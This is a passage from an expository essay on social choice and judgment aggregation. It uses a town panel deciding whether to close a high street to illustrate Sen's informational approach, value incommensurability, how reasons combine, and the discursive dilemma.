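| Nine members | 4 good, 5 poor: median "poor" | 9 acceptable: median "acceptable" | Lawn |
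| Eleven members | 6 good, 5 poor: median "good" | 2 excellent, 9 acceptable: median "acceptable" | Fountain |

The newcomers preferred the lawn, which would have won if they had stayed at home. Theorists call this the no-show paradox. According to Hackage, Balinski and Laraki consider it insignificant next to Arrow's and Condorcet's paradoxes and the danger of manipulation, and only grading methods that add up points avoid it. Accepting the paradox seems a fair trade for a fixed panel whose members all grade every option. A town that keeps an online questionnaire open for months has more reason to worry, since residents decide whether to take part.

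### Which comparisons a rule needs

Each of these disputes is about how one member's grade relates to another's. In *On Weights and Measures*, the Indian economist Amartya Sen (1977) gave the question a general form by treating the conditions on a rule as limits on the information it may use. A theorist lists the recodings that leave the meaning of the members' inputs unchanged, then requires the rule to give the same ranking after any of them. The more recodings on the list, the less information the rule can use.

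The table shows which rules remain if they must also follow unanimous preferences, treat members alike and compare two options using only the members' evaluations of those two. It draws on two surveys, *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) and *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006).

| What is comparable between people | Recodings that must leave the ranking unchanged | Rules that remain |
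|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate scale for each member | None |
| Levels | Any order-preserving recoding, the same for everyone | The value at a fixed position, such as the lowest or the median |
| Differences | A common unit, but a separate zero for each member | The total, except perhaps to break ties |
| Levels and differences | A common unit and a common zero | Totals, fixed positions and some others |

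(The entry for levels also assumes that small changes in the inputs never make the ranking jump. The tie-break in majority judgment violates that assumption.)

The row for "nothing" includes Sen's result that interval scales don't help without comparisons between people. Blackorby and Bossert give a short proof. A rule comparing two options has two numbers from each member, and a change of unit and zero can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order. If Ben gives the lawn a 6 and the fountain a 4, the clerk can multiply by 50 and subtract 200 to get 100 and 0. The size of the gap therefore carries no information. It could mean something only in comparison with Ben's rating of a third option, which the independence condition forbids the rule to use.

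If everyone on a panel means the same thing by each grade, the levels of their grades are comparable. When Ana calls one plan good and Ben calls another acceptable, Ana rates the first plan higher than Ben rates the second. This comparability is enough for the median, and Balinski and Laraki derived the same family of fixed-position rules as those in the table in a different way. Sen built his framework for well-being, but he points out that its formal structure is not specific to utility (Sen 1999). It can therefore apply to grades, even though Balinski and Laraki insist that a grade has nothing to do with utility, since a judge may give a high grade to a wine he dislikes.

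Comparable levels also allow rules other than the median. The panel could rank plans by their lowest grade, which would put the flower bed ("acceptable") above the skate ramp ("terrible"). Roberts reports that the lowest position is the only one left if the rule must also give people who are worse off at least as much weight as people who are better off. But ranking by the lowest grade lets one harsh grader lower any plan's grade to "terrible". A compromise is to take the seventh highest of the nine grades, so that a plan counts as good only if at least seven members call it good or better. The ramp would still count as terrible, and the rule would need no more information than the median does. However, as many as seven members could be in a position to lower a plan's grade, compared with at most five under the median.

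It is less clear where comparable levels come from when members judge how a plan affects people's lives. Hylland (2012), in *Subjective interpersonal comparison*, describes the usual approach, which starts from a single ranking of pairs, each made up of a situation and a person. On the high street, this ranking would have to settle whether it is worse to be the chemist with the street closed or the mother at the crossing with it open. Hylland notes that many of the negative results, including Arrow's, do not arise with such a ranking.

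But the nine members may each draw up a different ranking. Greaves and Lederman (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that a problem related to Arrow's theorem arises when the group tries to combine the members' comparisons between people. They recommend giving up independence when combining these comparisons. A group that agrees on what its grades mean avoids this problem, which is another reason for the panel to spend an evening on practice cases.

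Comparisons between people also don't have to be exact. Sen (1970) observed in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* that people often make judgments that need some comparability between people, but not full comparability. He later gave the example of Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined loss of the other Romans, even if nobody can say by how much. Verbal grades allow similar judgments. Suppose the panel agrees that the step from "poor" to "acceptable" is the same size for every member, that the step from "acceptable" to "excellent" is too, and that neither step is more than three times the other. A fountain with one "excellent" and eight "poor" would beat the lawn on average only if the upper step were more than eight times the lower one, so the lawn wins under every coding the panel allows. With four "excellent" and five "poor",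 the fountain wins if the upper step is more than 1.25 times the lower one, so the result depends on which of the allowed codings is used.

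## Weighing reasons of different kinds

The street panel avoided weighing clean air against trade by agreeing to close the street only if both conditions held. It can't avoid this if every available plan does poorly on one or the other. Suppose the choice is between Closure, which would make the air much cleaner but put several shops out of business, and Open, which would keep the shops and leave the air as it is. Even if all nine members mean the same thing by "good" and "poor", they still have to decide how much cleaner the air must be to make up for losing the shops.

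People can often compare two things without a common unit. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, trace interest in such problems to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal. The diagonal is still plainly longer than the side. Similarly, the panel may be unable to say how much soot would offset the loss of a shop, and still be sure that saving one market stall wouldn't justify air that puts children in hospital.

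The members need a standard for comparing the plans, such as what would be best for the town's residents over the next ten years. Without one, the question "Is clean air better than shops?" has no answer. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such a standard a covering consideration.

### The small-improvement argument

Some options are hard to compare even when people agree on a standard. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, because a slightly improved legal career still wouldn't seem better than the musical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the general argument.

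1. Closure is neither better nor worse than Open.
2. Closure with a row of trees, which would filter out a little more soot, is better than Closure alone.
3. Closure with trees is not better than Open.
4. Therefore Closure is not better than Open, not worse, and not equally good.

Step 1 already excludes "better" and "worse", so the trees are there to exclude equality. If Closure and Open were exactly equal, anything better than Closure would also be better than Open. So if Closure with the trees is not better than Open, the original two options were not equal.

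Some philosophers reject the argument because they think one plan may be better without anyone knowing it. That is often true in practice, and a survey of shoppers might help the panel more than philosophy. But the members could agree on every forecast and still be unable to rank the plans. Chang also doubts that there is always a precise truth about whether one more dollar of salary would make a career in banking better than one in interior design.

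### Incomparable, on a par, or vague

Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. Each has reasons in its favour, but no comparison between them is true.

Chang thinks two options can compare in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to a hack. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hack, so those two are comparable. She claims that a small change in one respect can't turn two very different artists from comparable to incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with each sculptor back up the line, including Michelangelo. Since "better", "worse" and "equal" all seem false of Mozart and Michelangelo, some other relation must hold between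 them.

Luke Elson objects that this argument relies on vagueness. A similar argument about a line of men, each with one hair fewer than the last, would seem to prove that nobody is bald.

John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, argues that these cases involve nothing more than vagueness. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from purple to pure red. Colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange and colours near the purple end definitely are not, but the word "redder" has no sharp boundary between them. Broome assumes supervaluation, a theory that treats a vague word as having many precise meanings, or sharpenings. A sentence is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. Some sharpenings of "better for the town" put Closure ahead and others put Open ahead. The trees improve Closure's standing on every sharpening,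 but not by enough to put it ahead on all of them.

Broome once supported this reading with a formal rule, the collapsing principle. Under this principle, if Open is definitely not better than Closure, and it is unsettled whether Closure is better than Open, then Closure is definitely better. Elson found a counterexample. He prefers large countries for his holidays and doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is not large, and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not better than France, and it is unsettled whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which would be true only if France were definitely large. Broome now accepts that the principle sometimes fails, though he still thinks it may hold in common cases.

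Chang's main objection to Broome is that people can settle a vague case by stipulation, but not a hard comparison. If it is vague whether a man is bald, people can stipulate that he is, and no question remains. But if a teacher can't say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful, declaring Timmy's the winner doesn't answer the question. Defenders of vagueness reply that people feel uneasy about such a ruling because the stakes are high or because others might have ruled differently. Chang answers that little depends on the finger paintings, yet the question is still open. Her point has some force for a council, because if it decrees that air counts for exactly half, the butcher can still reasonably ask whether half was right.

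### What the panel may choose

These readings affect which choices a group can justify. On a strict view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls optimisation, a choice is justified only if it is at least as good as every alternative. If Closure and Open are incomparable, the panel can't justify choosing either. Amartya Sen proposed a weaker test, maximisation, under which a group may choose an option if no alternative is better. The panel could then choose Open or Closure with trees, but not Closure alone if the trees are available.

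Raz similarly thinks reason supports choosing either of two incomparable options. Chang disagrees because she thinks a justified choice needs a positive comparison between the options, which is available when they are on a par but not when they are incomparable. On Broome's reading, it is vague which plan is better, and it may be equally vague which plan the panel is permitted to choose.

A harder problem appears when the group chooses twice. Suppose the panel chooses Open over Closure with trees this year. Next year, when the money for the trees is gone, the question comes up again and the panel chooses Closure over Open. Neither choice looks wrong by itself, but the town now has Closure without trees when it could have had Closure with them.

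Broome regards this as evidence for vagueness. On every sharpening of "better", either Closure with trees was better than Open, so the first choice was wrong, or Open was better than Closure alone, so the second was. The panel therefore definitely made a mistake, although nobody may be able to say which choice it was. He finds no satisfactory explanation of what went wrong if the plans are incomparable or on a par.

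Chang replies that nothing has necessarily gone wrong. She thinks a person who faces options on a par can commit to one and so create a new reason for it, or can drift into one without committing. The freedom to change direction later, even at some loss, is part of running one's own life. This is more convincing for a person changing careers than for a council. The designer who becomes a banker bears the loss from her own change of mind, but when a council changes its mind, the loss may fall on residents who had no part in the decision.

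Many groups would use a tie-breaker, such as choosing the cheapest plan among those that no other plan beats. Herlitz (2019), in *Nondeterminacy, Two-Step Models, and Justified Choice*, shows that such two-step methods risk violating a basic consistency condition. If a group chooses an option from a long list, it should still be willing to choose it from a shorter list that includes it. Suppose Closure costs £100,000, Open £200,000 because the road needs repaving, and Closure with trees £300,000. With all three available, the first step removes Closure, because the version with trees is better, and the panel chooses Open as the cheaper of the other two. If someone then withdraws the plan with trees, which the panel had not chosen, the first step no longer removes Closure, and the panel chooses it over Open because it is cheaper.

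Herlitz and Sadek (2021), in *Social choice, nondeterminacy and public reasoning*, suggest that a society should use its criteria to eliminate options and then deliberate in public to generate new reasons for choosing among the rest. The panel might learn during such a discussion that the town had promised the shopkeepers ten years of traffic when it sold them their leases. If the discussion produced nothing new, the panel would have to choose without a decisive reason.

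### Reasons that don't add up

So far, each plan has had one main reason in its favour. When a plan has several, the obvious method is to give each a weight and add the weights. Nair's *How Do Reasons Accrue?* begins with a case in which this works. You can reach a cinema and a restaurant only by crossing a bridge with a $25 toll. If the film is worth $20 to you and the meal $15, neither alone justifies the toll, but together they do.

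Now suppose the film and the meal are at the same time. You still have two reasons to cross, but you can act on only one, and the second adds nothing. Nair takes another case from John Horty, in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run. Together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because rain makes the heat easier to bear. Henry Prakken, who works on formal models of argument, has published similar counterexamples.

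Reasons for beliefs can fail to add up too. In Nair's example, John and Bill avoid each other, and you wonder whether exactly one of them will come to a party. Suppose the chance that only John comes is 29 per cent, that only Bill comes 29 per cent, that both come 1 per cent and that neither comes 41 per cent.

| What you learn | Chance that exactly one of them comes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% |
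| John is coming | 97% |
| Bill is coming | 97% |
| Both are coming | 0% |

Each piece of news is a strong reason to believe that exactly one will come, and the two together prove that this is false.

Nair suggests that addition fails here because the reasons are derivative, meaning that they get their force from other reasons. The film is a reason to cross the bridge only because crossing is the way to see it. If the clerk lists what ultimately matters, which is enjoying the film and enjoying the meal, it is clear that only one of these is available and there is nothing to add together. Similarly, the runner cares about being hot or wet, so the rain is not in itself a reason to stay at home. The runner can ask how unpleasant a run in warm rain would be.

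The same check catches the overlap between air and children's health, which can distort a sum of weights as well as a count of mentions. Suppose a member gives cleaner air a weight of 6, children's health 4 and trade 8. Closing the street wins by 10 to 8, but if more than 2 of the 6 points for air are for its effect on children's health, those points are counted twice and trade should win. In *Normative metaphysics for accountants*, Maguire and Snedegar (2021) treat overlapping reasons as a threat to the idea of balancing reasons, but they defend the idea.

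Nair admits that his solution is limited, because theories of what matters differ on which reasons are basic, and the standard theory of how evidence supports a hypothesis does not distinguish basic from derivative support. For the panel, adding up the reasons would also no longer test anyone's judgment if someone could redescribe them whenever a total looked wrong. The members should therefore agree on the descriptions before they see the totals.

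Jonathan Dancy raised a deeper doubt about fixed weights. He defends holism, the view that a consideration can be a reason in one setting and a weaker reason, no reason or even an opposite reason in another. One of his examples, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, is that a promise is normally a reason to do what one promised, but perhaps not if someone coerced the promise. The opposite view, atomism, is that a reason has the same force in every setting.

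Holists distinguish facts that determine whether something is a reason at all from facts that make a reason stronger or weaker. Losing the chemist is a reason against closing the street. That reason is stronger if there is no other chemist within ten miles, but the clerk shouldn't add the distance as a separate reason, because it wouldn't count against the plan if the chemist were staying.

An atomist can again reply by describing the reasons more precisely. On this view, the reason to keep a promise was always that one had made it freely, and the reason against the closure was always that people would have to travel ten miles for their medicine. Reasons described this way may have stable weights that the clerk can add. Dancy thinks the exceptions are endless, so no finite set of principles could list them. His critics doubt that holism implies this. As a precaution, a group can weigh the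 reasons afresh for each plan without settling this dispute. The weight the town gives "lost parking" on a street with a bus stop could be badly wrong for a street without one.

### Criteria as voters

A panel that distrusts weights might rank the plans on each criterion and then combine the rankings. The criteria would then take the place of voters, and Arrow's theorem seems to apply. All five of its conditions carry over, including the condition that no single criterion should always prevail. With three or more plans and at least two criteria, no method of combining the rankings can meet all five conditions.

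Samir Okasha made this argument about science in a 2011 paper, *Theory Choice and Social Choice*. The historian Thomas Kuhn had written that scientists judge theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that there is no single formula for combining these criteria. Kuhn thought many ways of combining them were acceptable. Okasha pointed out that if each criterion only ranks the theories, Arrow's theorem implies that no way of combining them is acceptable.

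Susan Hurley answered a similar worry about conflicting values in ethics in the 1980s, and Michael Morreau later made a related reply to Okasha. Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must work for every possible combination of rankings. That makes sense for voters, who may rank the same plans in any order. But a theory's simplicity depends on what the theory says, so the simpler of two theories can't become the more complicated one unless the theories themselves change. If only one ranking by simplicity is possible, a rule doesn't need to handle the others.

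The reply works less well for criteria that depend on changing evidence. New measurements can change which theory is more accurate, and a new traffic survey can change which plan is better for trade. Even so, the panel's method only has to handle the rankings the panel might plausibly meet, which are far fewer than Arrow's condition covers.

Economists have also proved versions of the theorem for a single fixed set of rankings. These versions assume that if the criteria rank two pairs of plans in the same pattern, the overall ranking treats both pairs alike. The panel has no reason to accept this assumption. One plan might make the air much cleaner but force one shop to close, while another might make it slightly cleaner but force ten to close. Compared with leaving the street alone, both plans are better for air and worse for trade, but the panel could sensibly welcome the first and reject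 the second.

A group can also put its reasons in order of priority. In *A Logic for Collective Choice*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) describe three friends choosing a film. Ann most wants a cartoon comedy, then any comedy, then any work of fiction. Jiang and colleagues show that rules for merging such lists can meet versions of Arrow's other conditions if monotonicity replaces independence. Monotonicity requires that if every member's list places an option at least as high as before, the group's list does too. Their method needs no weights, but under a strict order of priority, even a small gain on a higher priority outweighs any loss on a lower one. If the panel puts "cleaner air" first and "no lost shops" second, a plan that barely improves the air and ruins every shop ranks above one that saves every shop but leaves the air unchanged.

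Okasha proposed the same solution Sen had found for voters, which is to use more information than rankings contain. For the panel, this means giving some indication of how much cleaner the air would be and how much trade the shops would lose.

### What holds under every weight

The panel can do this without agreeing on an exact weight. Suppose it scores three plans, P, Q and R, from 0 to 10 on air and on trade. The members agree only that air should have between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight and trade the rest.

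| Plan | Air | Trade | Total, weight on air 0.4 | Total, weight on air 0.5 | Total, weight on air 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Q | 4 | 6 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| R | 3 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

If w is the weight on air, P's total is 8w + 3(1 − w), or 3 + 5w. The totals for Q and R are 6 − 2w and 4 − w. P and Q tie when w is 3/7, or about 0.43. Q leads below that weight and P leads above it. R is last throughout the range, which the clerk can confirm by checking only the two ends, because each total changes at a steady rate.

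Sen used this approach for comparisons between people, as in his example of Nero and the other Romans. The group asserts a ranking only where every admitted weighting supports it, so the panel can state that R is the worst plan but must leave open whether P is better than Q. The approach has the same form as Broome's account of vagueness, with each weighting as one sharpening of "better for the town".

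The example also fits the small-improvement argument. If a row of trees raises P's air score from 8 to 8.2, P improves under every weight, but at a weight of 0.4 it still scores 5.08 to Q's 5.2, so the comparison remains open. P would need an air score above 8.5 to beat Q throughout the range.

The weights can also show when two of the panel's choices are inconsistent. If the panel chooses Q over P with trees, its choice fits only weights of up to about 0.417. If it later chooses P without trees over Q, that choice fits only weights of at least about 0.429, so no single weight fits both. A clerk who records the weights that fit each decision can warn the panel before it makes the second one, and members who have changed their minds about air can then say so.

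How much the panel can conclude depends on who sets the range of weights. If one member insists on including a weight of 0.1 for air, P's total at that weight is 3.5 and R's is 3.9, so the panel can no longer say that R is last. A rule that includes every member's weight lets any one member reopen a settled comparison. A narrower range settles more comparisons, but it may exclude a member's sincere view.

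The panel could try to avoid scores and weights by using a Borda count, with air and trade as the two voters. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, Q gets 5 points, P 4 and R 3. But on air, P leads Q by 4 points on the panel's scale and Q leads R by 1, while the Borda count gives each lead one point. *Normative uncertainty and social choice* (Tarsney, 2019) discusses this problem in William MacAskill's proposal to let a person who is unsure which moral theory is right combine the theories' rankings by a weighted Borda count. One objection is that the method seems to turn rankings into quantities.

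The panel's scores are also an assumption. Someone had to choose the 8 for air and the 3 for trade, and the range of weights has meaning only relative to those two scales. If the right score for P on trade were 0, P would have 3.2 at a weight of 0.4 on air, and R, with 3.6, would no longer be last. Adding the scores also assumes that air and trade don't affect each other's importance, which a holist would question. The claim that Q is better than R needs much weaker assumptions, because Q is better for both air and trade. It stays ahead of R under any weights, and under any rescoring that keeps the order of the plans on each criterion.

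## Combining reasons with verdicts

A group can agree on how its reasons settle a question and still fail to reach one position. For example, the members of the street panel agree that the street should close if and only if the air would become markedly cleaner (A) and the shops would survive (T). But Members 1 to 3 accept both conditions, Members 4 to 6 accept only A, and Members 7 to 9 accept only T.

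Under a premise-based procedure, the group votes on each reason and derives the verdict from the results. Both conditions pass by 6 votes to 3, and the street closes. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the group votes on the verdict alone, and closure fails by 6 votes to 3. The members hold the same opinions in both cases, so whoever chooses the procedure determines the verdict.

### From the doctrinal paradox to the discursive dilemma

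Lawyers noticed this problem in courts with several judges. In *The Many as One*, the American legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager give the example of a plaintiff who should win if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds both, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds a valid contract but no breach. The plaintiff wins if the court votes issue by issue and loses if it votes on the case as a whole. Kornhauser and Sager began writing about such cases in 1986 and called the problem the doctrinal paradox, after the legal doctrine that determines which issues decide a case. According to Moen, in *Collectivizing Public Reason*, the French mathematician Poisson had already recognised the problem in 1837.

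In 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit renamed it the discursive dilemma and argued that it affects committees, parties and legislatures as well as courts. It is a dilemma because the group must choose between following its members on every question and being consistent.

The conflict can be more extreme than on the street panel. Suppose the standard also required a new route for the buses, and a different three members doubted each of the three conditions. Every condition would pass by 6 votes to 3, so the premise-based procedure would close a street that all nine members want to leave open. Hedden describes a case of the same form in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*. The procedure can also reject something that everyone wants. In Moen's example, three Belgian regions all favour a common currency, one for lower transaction costs, one for lower inflation and one for lower interest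 rates. Any of these reasons would be sufficient, but two of the three regions reject each one, so the procedure rejects the currency.

How often the two procedures disagree depends on what members tend to believe. If every answer about two conditions were a coin toss, both conditions would pass in about a quarter of large groups. Within each group, only about a quarter of members would accept both, so closure would almost never win a direct vote. List therefore gives 25 per cent as the limiting frequency of disagreement, about three times the figure for majority cycles among three options. Real opinions can make disagreement rarer or more common. If each member independently has a 60 per cent chance of accepting each condition, only about 36 per cent will accept both, and in a large enough group the procedures will almost certainly disagree.

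### List and Pettit's theorem

Changing the voting threshold doesn't solve the problem. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining answers to logically connected questions can meet all four of the conditions they set.

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every combination of members' answers, provided that each member answers every question and does so consistently.
- **Anonymity.** All members count equally, so the result stays the same if two members swap answers.
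- **Systematicity.** The group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and it depends on them in the same way for every question.
- **Collective rationality.** The group answers every question, and its answers are consistent.

The street panel shows why. Exactly six members support each of three claims: the air would become markedly cleaner, the shops would survive, and the street should stay open. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, it judges that both conditions are met and that the street should stay open, which contradicts the agreed standard. If it rejects them, it must accept their opposites, because it has to answer every question. It then judges that neither condition is met and that the street should close, which also contradicts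 the standard.

This argument applies equally to rules other than majority voting, such as one that requires seven votes or a perverse one that accepts whatever an even number of members support. The theorem covers any group of three or more, although the numbers in the example have to change with the size of the group.

### What a group can give up

Some groups don't need a rule that works for every combination of answers. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who answer yes are on one side of all those who answer no. The majority's answers are then the middle member's answers, and they are consistent because hers are. If Members 7 to 9 decided that closure would achieve nothing for the air or the shops, the panel could form such a line, and majority voting would produce "cleaner air, failing shops, leave it open". Discussion may help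 a group reach this kind of pattern, as it may with rankings, but List adds that it won't always work when members start far apart.

The panel could also leave some questions unanswered by accepting a claim only if at least seven of its nine members support it. Under this rule, the group can never contradict itself. At most two members reject any accepted claim, so if the group accepted both conditions and also rejected closure, at most six members would disagree with at least one of these three positions. At least three members would then have to hold all three, which no consistent member can do. But on the actual panel no claim has seven supporters, so the group would have no position on anything, and cars would keep using the street. The group can also accept both reasons for closure without accepting closure, even though it follows from them. If seven members accept A, seven accept T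 and five accept both, the group accepts A and T but takes no position on closure.

The premise-based procedure does not treat all questions equally. The group votes on some first and works out the answers to the rest. List generalises this to any order of questions, and on the panel the order matters a great deal.

| Questions the panel votes on | Results of the votes | What the panel must then conclude |
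|---|---|---|
| Air and trade | Cleaner air, surviving shops | Close the street |
| Air and the verdict | Cleaner air, street stays open | The shops would not survive |
| Trade and the verdict | Surviving shops, street stays open | The air would not become markedly cleaner |

In the last two rows, the panel has to announce something about the shops or the air that six of its nine members believe is false. There may be a good reason to use a particular order, such as a legal test that states its parts in that order. Without such a reason, a chair who knows the members' opinions can choose the result by choosing the order.

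Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2014) object to systematicity itself in *Counting Votes for Aggregating Judgments*, because it stops a group from comparing the support for different claims. Suppose that on a seven-member panel, three members accept both conditions, two accept only A and two accept only T. A and T each have five supporters, and leaving the street open has four. Since the group can't keep all three claims, Everaere and colleagues would give up the one with the least support, and the street would close. They point out that if members judge independently and reliably, a claim with more votes is more likely to be true. The nine-member panel has no least-supported claim to give up, because all three have six supporters.

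### The nearest consistent position

Distance-based rules apply the same idea to whole positions. Pigozzi (2006), in *Belief merging and the discursive dilemma*, found both the premise-based and the conclusion-based procedures unsatisfactory and borrowed a method that artificial intelligence researchers had developed for merging sets of beliefs. The method considers only consistent positions, so its result can't contain a contradiction. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) attributes the version most relevant here to Miller and Osherson. In that version, the clerk measures how far each consistent position is from each member's own, adds up the distances and chooses the position with the smallest total. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of questions on which two positions differ.

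| Consistent position | Distance from each of Members 1–3 | From each of Members 4–6 | From each of Members 7–9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air, surviving shops, close | 0 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Cleaner air, failing shops, leave open | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| No cleaner air, surviving shops, leave open | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| No cleaner air, failing shops, leave open | 3 | 1 | 1 | 15 |

The rule excludes only the last position, which no member holds, and leaves a tie between closing the street and two different explanations for leaving it open. A single change of mind can break the tie. If Member 9 becomes convinced that the air would be cleaner, the first position wins with a total of 10, and the street closes although members oppose closing it by 5 votes to 4. If Member 3 instead stops believing the shops would survive, the second position wins with 10, and the panel declares that the shops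 would fail although members believe the opposite by 5 votes to 4. In both cases the rule overturns the narrowest majority, because siding with four members against five adds only one to the total.

The result depends on how the clerk lists the questions. Suppose the list has separate entries for "the shops survive" and "the shop workers keep their jobs", and each member answers both the same way. The totals for the first three positions become 15, 18 and 15, so the position of Members 4 to 6 is no longer part of the tie. Double counting can therefore affect this rule, just as it can distort a tally of mentions.

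The result also depends on how the clerk measures distance. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) calls it highly arguable whether the Hamming distance is the best choice. Members 1 and 4 differ on two questions, trade and the verdict, but they have only one real disagreement, since each member's verdict follows from what they believe about trade. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) describes an alternative that counts steps between neighbouring positions. Two positions are neighbours if no other consistent position preserves everything they agree on. Members 1 and 4 are then one step apart, while Members 4 and 7, who disagree about both air and trade, are two steps apart. The totals become 6, 9, 9 and 12, and the street closes. On this panel, the measure in effect counts only disagreements about the two conditions, so it gives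 the same result as the premise-based procedure.

### Justifying a majority verdict

A group that wants to keep its majority verdict can place weaker requirements on its reasons. Nehring and Puppe (2009), in *Justifiable Group Choice*, start with the majority's verdict and ask whether the group can support it by combining its members' views on each reason separately.

Under the panel's present standard it can't, because the answers on A and T always determine the verdict. Nehring and Puppe report that in such a case, the only rule that treats members alike and decides each question separately is to accept a claim only when every member accepts it. The panel would then reject closure, but it would also have to deny both conditions, though six members accept each one.

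The panel has more options if the reasons sometimes leave the verdict open. Suppose it agrees that cleaner air is necessary for closure, and that cleaner air and surviving shops together are sufficient. If the air would improve but the shops would fail, each member may vote for or against closure. The panel can now decide the verdict and A by majority, and accept T only if all nine members do. On the votes above, it would leave the street open, accept that the air would improve and decline to accept that the shops would survive.

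These answers can never conflict. Anyone who votes for closure must accept A, so if there is a majority for closure, there is also a majority for A. If everyone accepts T, anyone who accepts A must also vote for closure, so if there is a majority for A, there is also a majority for closure. The drawback is that a single pessimist can prevent the panel from saying that the shops would survive.

Nehring and Puppe show when a group can avoid such vetoes. Either no combination of reasons can force a yes, or none can force a no. Each reason must also always count in the same direction. A hiring committee, for example, might agree that teaching experience and decent research are necessary, without agreeing that any list of achievements would oblige it to hire someone. If the street panel treated A and T as necessary but never sufficient, it could decide everything by majority. It would report that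 the air would improve, that the shops would survive and that the street should stay open.

That report is consistent, but it would not satisfy a resident who asks why the street is still full of cars. The panel has avoided the contradiction by stating reasons that are not enough to settle its verdict. Such a gap is more reasonable when the group has other reasons that nobody recorded. Nehring and Puppe imagine an employer who hires anyone who meets at least five of ten criteria but has asked about only seven. A candidate who meets three of the seven may or may not qualify. Free-text answers often leave a clerk in the same position, because members rarely write down everything that matters to them.

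### Should the reasons or the verdict prevail?

Pettit would follow the reasons. According to Kornhauser and Sager, he holds that a group may impose a decision on its members only if it has democratically committed itself to propositions that support the decision, and if members have had a proper chance to contest those propositions. The next street's panel could also use the findings on A and T as a test, as later judges use a court's reasons.

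Kornhauser and Sager reply that this can't be right for every decision, giving the example of three friends choosing a restaurant. Patricia and Jane want to go to the bistro and Lisa wants ribs. Patricia thinks the bistro has better food. Jane thinks the ribs are better but prefers the bistro because it is just around the corner. If the friends vote on reasons, Patricia and Lisa agree that quality should decide, Jane and Lisa agree that the ribs are better, and all three end up eating ribs. It would be bizarre to overrule Jane because she cares about the walk. When people express preferences, over which they have the final say, the verdicts should count. When they make judgments, which can be right or wrong, it is an open question which vote to follow.

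Part of that question is which procedure is more likely to get the facts right. List considers people who have a 65 per cent chance of judging each of two conditions correctly. If both conditions hold, each person has only a 42 per cent chance of recognising this (0.65 × 0.65). The table applies his figures to a panel of nine, assuming all judgments are independent.

| The facts | Chance that the premise-based procedure is right | Chance that the conclusion-based procedure is right |
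|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so the street should close | 69% | 32% |
| One condition fails, so the street should stay open | 86% | 97% |

The premise-based procedure is much more likely to close a street that should close, while a vote on the verdict is better at preventing a wrong closure. A town that can easily remove the barriers may prefer the premise-based procedure. If closure would permanently ruin the shops, the town has more reason to vote on the verdict.

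Sometimes the verdict is easier to judge than the reasons. List imagines experts who have to decide whether a space shuttle is safe. If something is wrong, most of them can tell, but they suspect different parts. For each part, a majority finds no fault, so the premise-based procedure approves the launch.

Votes also don't record how sure people are. Suppose Members 1 to 3 each think there is a 60 per cent chance that the air would improve and an independent 60 per cent chance that the shops would survive. They would vote yes on both conditions, but they should vote against closure, because their own estimates imply only a 36 per cent chance that both hold. Closure would then lose a direct vote by 9 to 0, while each condition would still pass by 6 to 3. Kornhauser and Sager use a similar example about car emissions to argue against a general preference for voting on reasons, and they say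 that different degrees of confidence could favour the opposite conclusion.

In moral questions, it is also often unclear what counts as a reason and what counts as a verdict. Someone may be more certain that a law is unjust than of any principle that would explain why, and may revise the principle to fit that judgment. Kornhauser and Sager think a group should seek agreement on whatever its members are most firmly committed to, which may be the verdict.

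For courts, they favour letting the judges vote on which procedure to use in each case. This probably wouldn't resolve the disagreement on the street panel, because the six members who oppose closure will choose the procedure that keeps the street open if that is what they mainly care about. The town would do better to choose the procedure before anyone knows how the members will vote.

### Talking first, and pooling evidence

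Moen defends deliberation as a way for a group to find reasons it can offer as its own. He considers easier solutions, such as voting only on the decision and asking one person to write the justification. But he argues that having to find shared reasons gives members an incentive to tell each other what they know, and leads to outcomes they find more acceptable. Outsiders also learn which reasons the group finds most acceptable. This is a good argument for deliberating, but the panel still needs a voting rule, because its members may disagree in the same pattern afterward and face the same choice between procedures.

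Shared information also matters because of a dispute about what makes a group rational. Some philosophers think that people who believe exactly what their evidence supports will automatically have consistent beliefs. Lara Buchak and Pettit argued in 2015 that this isn't true of groups. They treated the members' opinions as the group's evidence, so that a majority for a claim gives the group a conclusive reason to believe it. The street panel would then have conclusive reasons to believe that the air will be cleaner, that the shops will survive, and that these won't both happen.

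Hedden replies that only truths can be evidence. If closure would in fact ruin the shops, the panel's evidence can't include the claim that they would survive, however many members believe it. The three majority opinions can't all be true, so they can't all be evidence. He concludes that what a group should believe depends on the group's evidence, not on a count of its members' beliefs.

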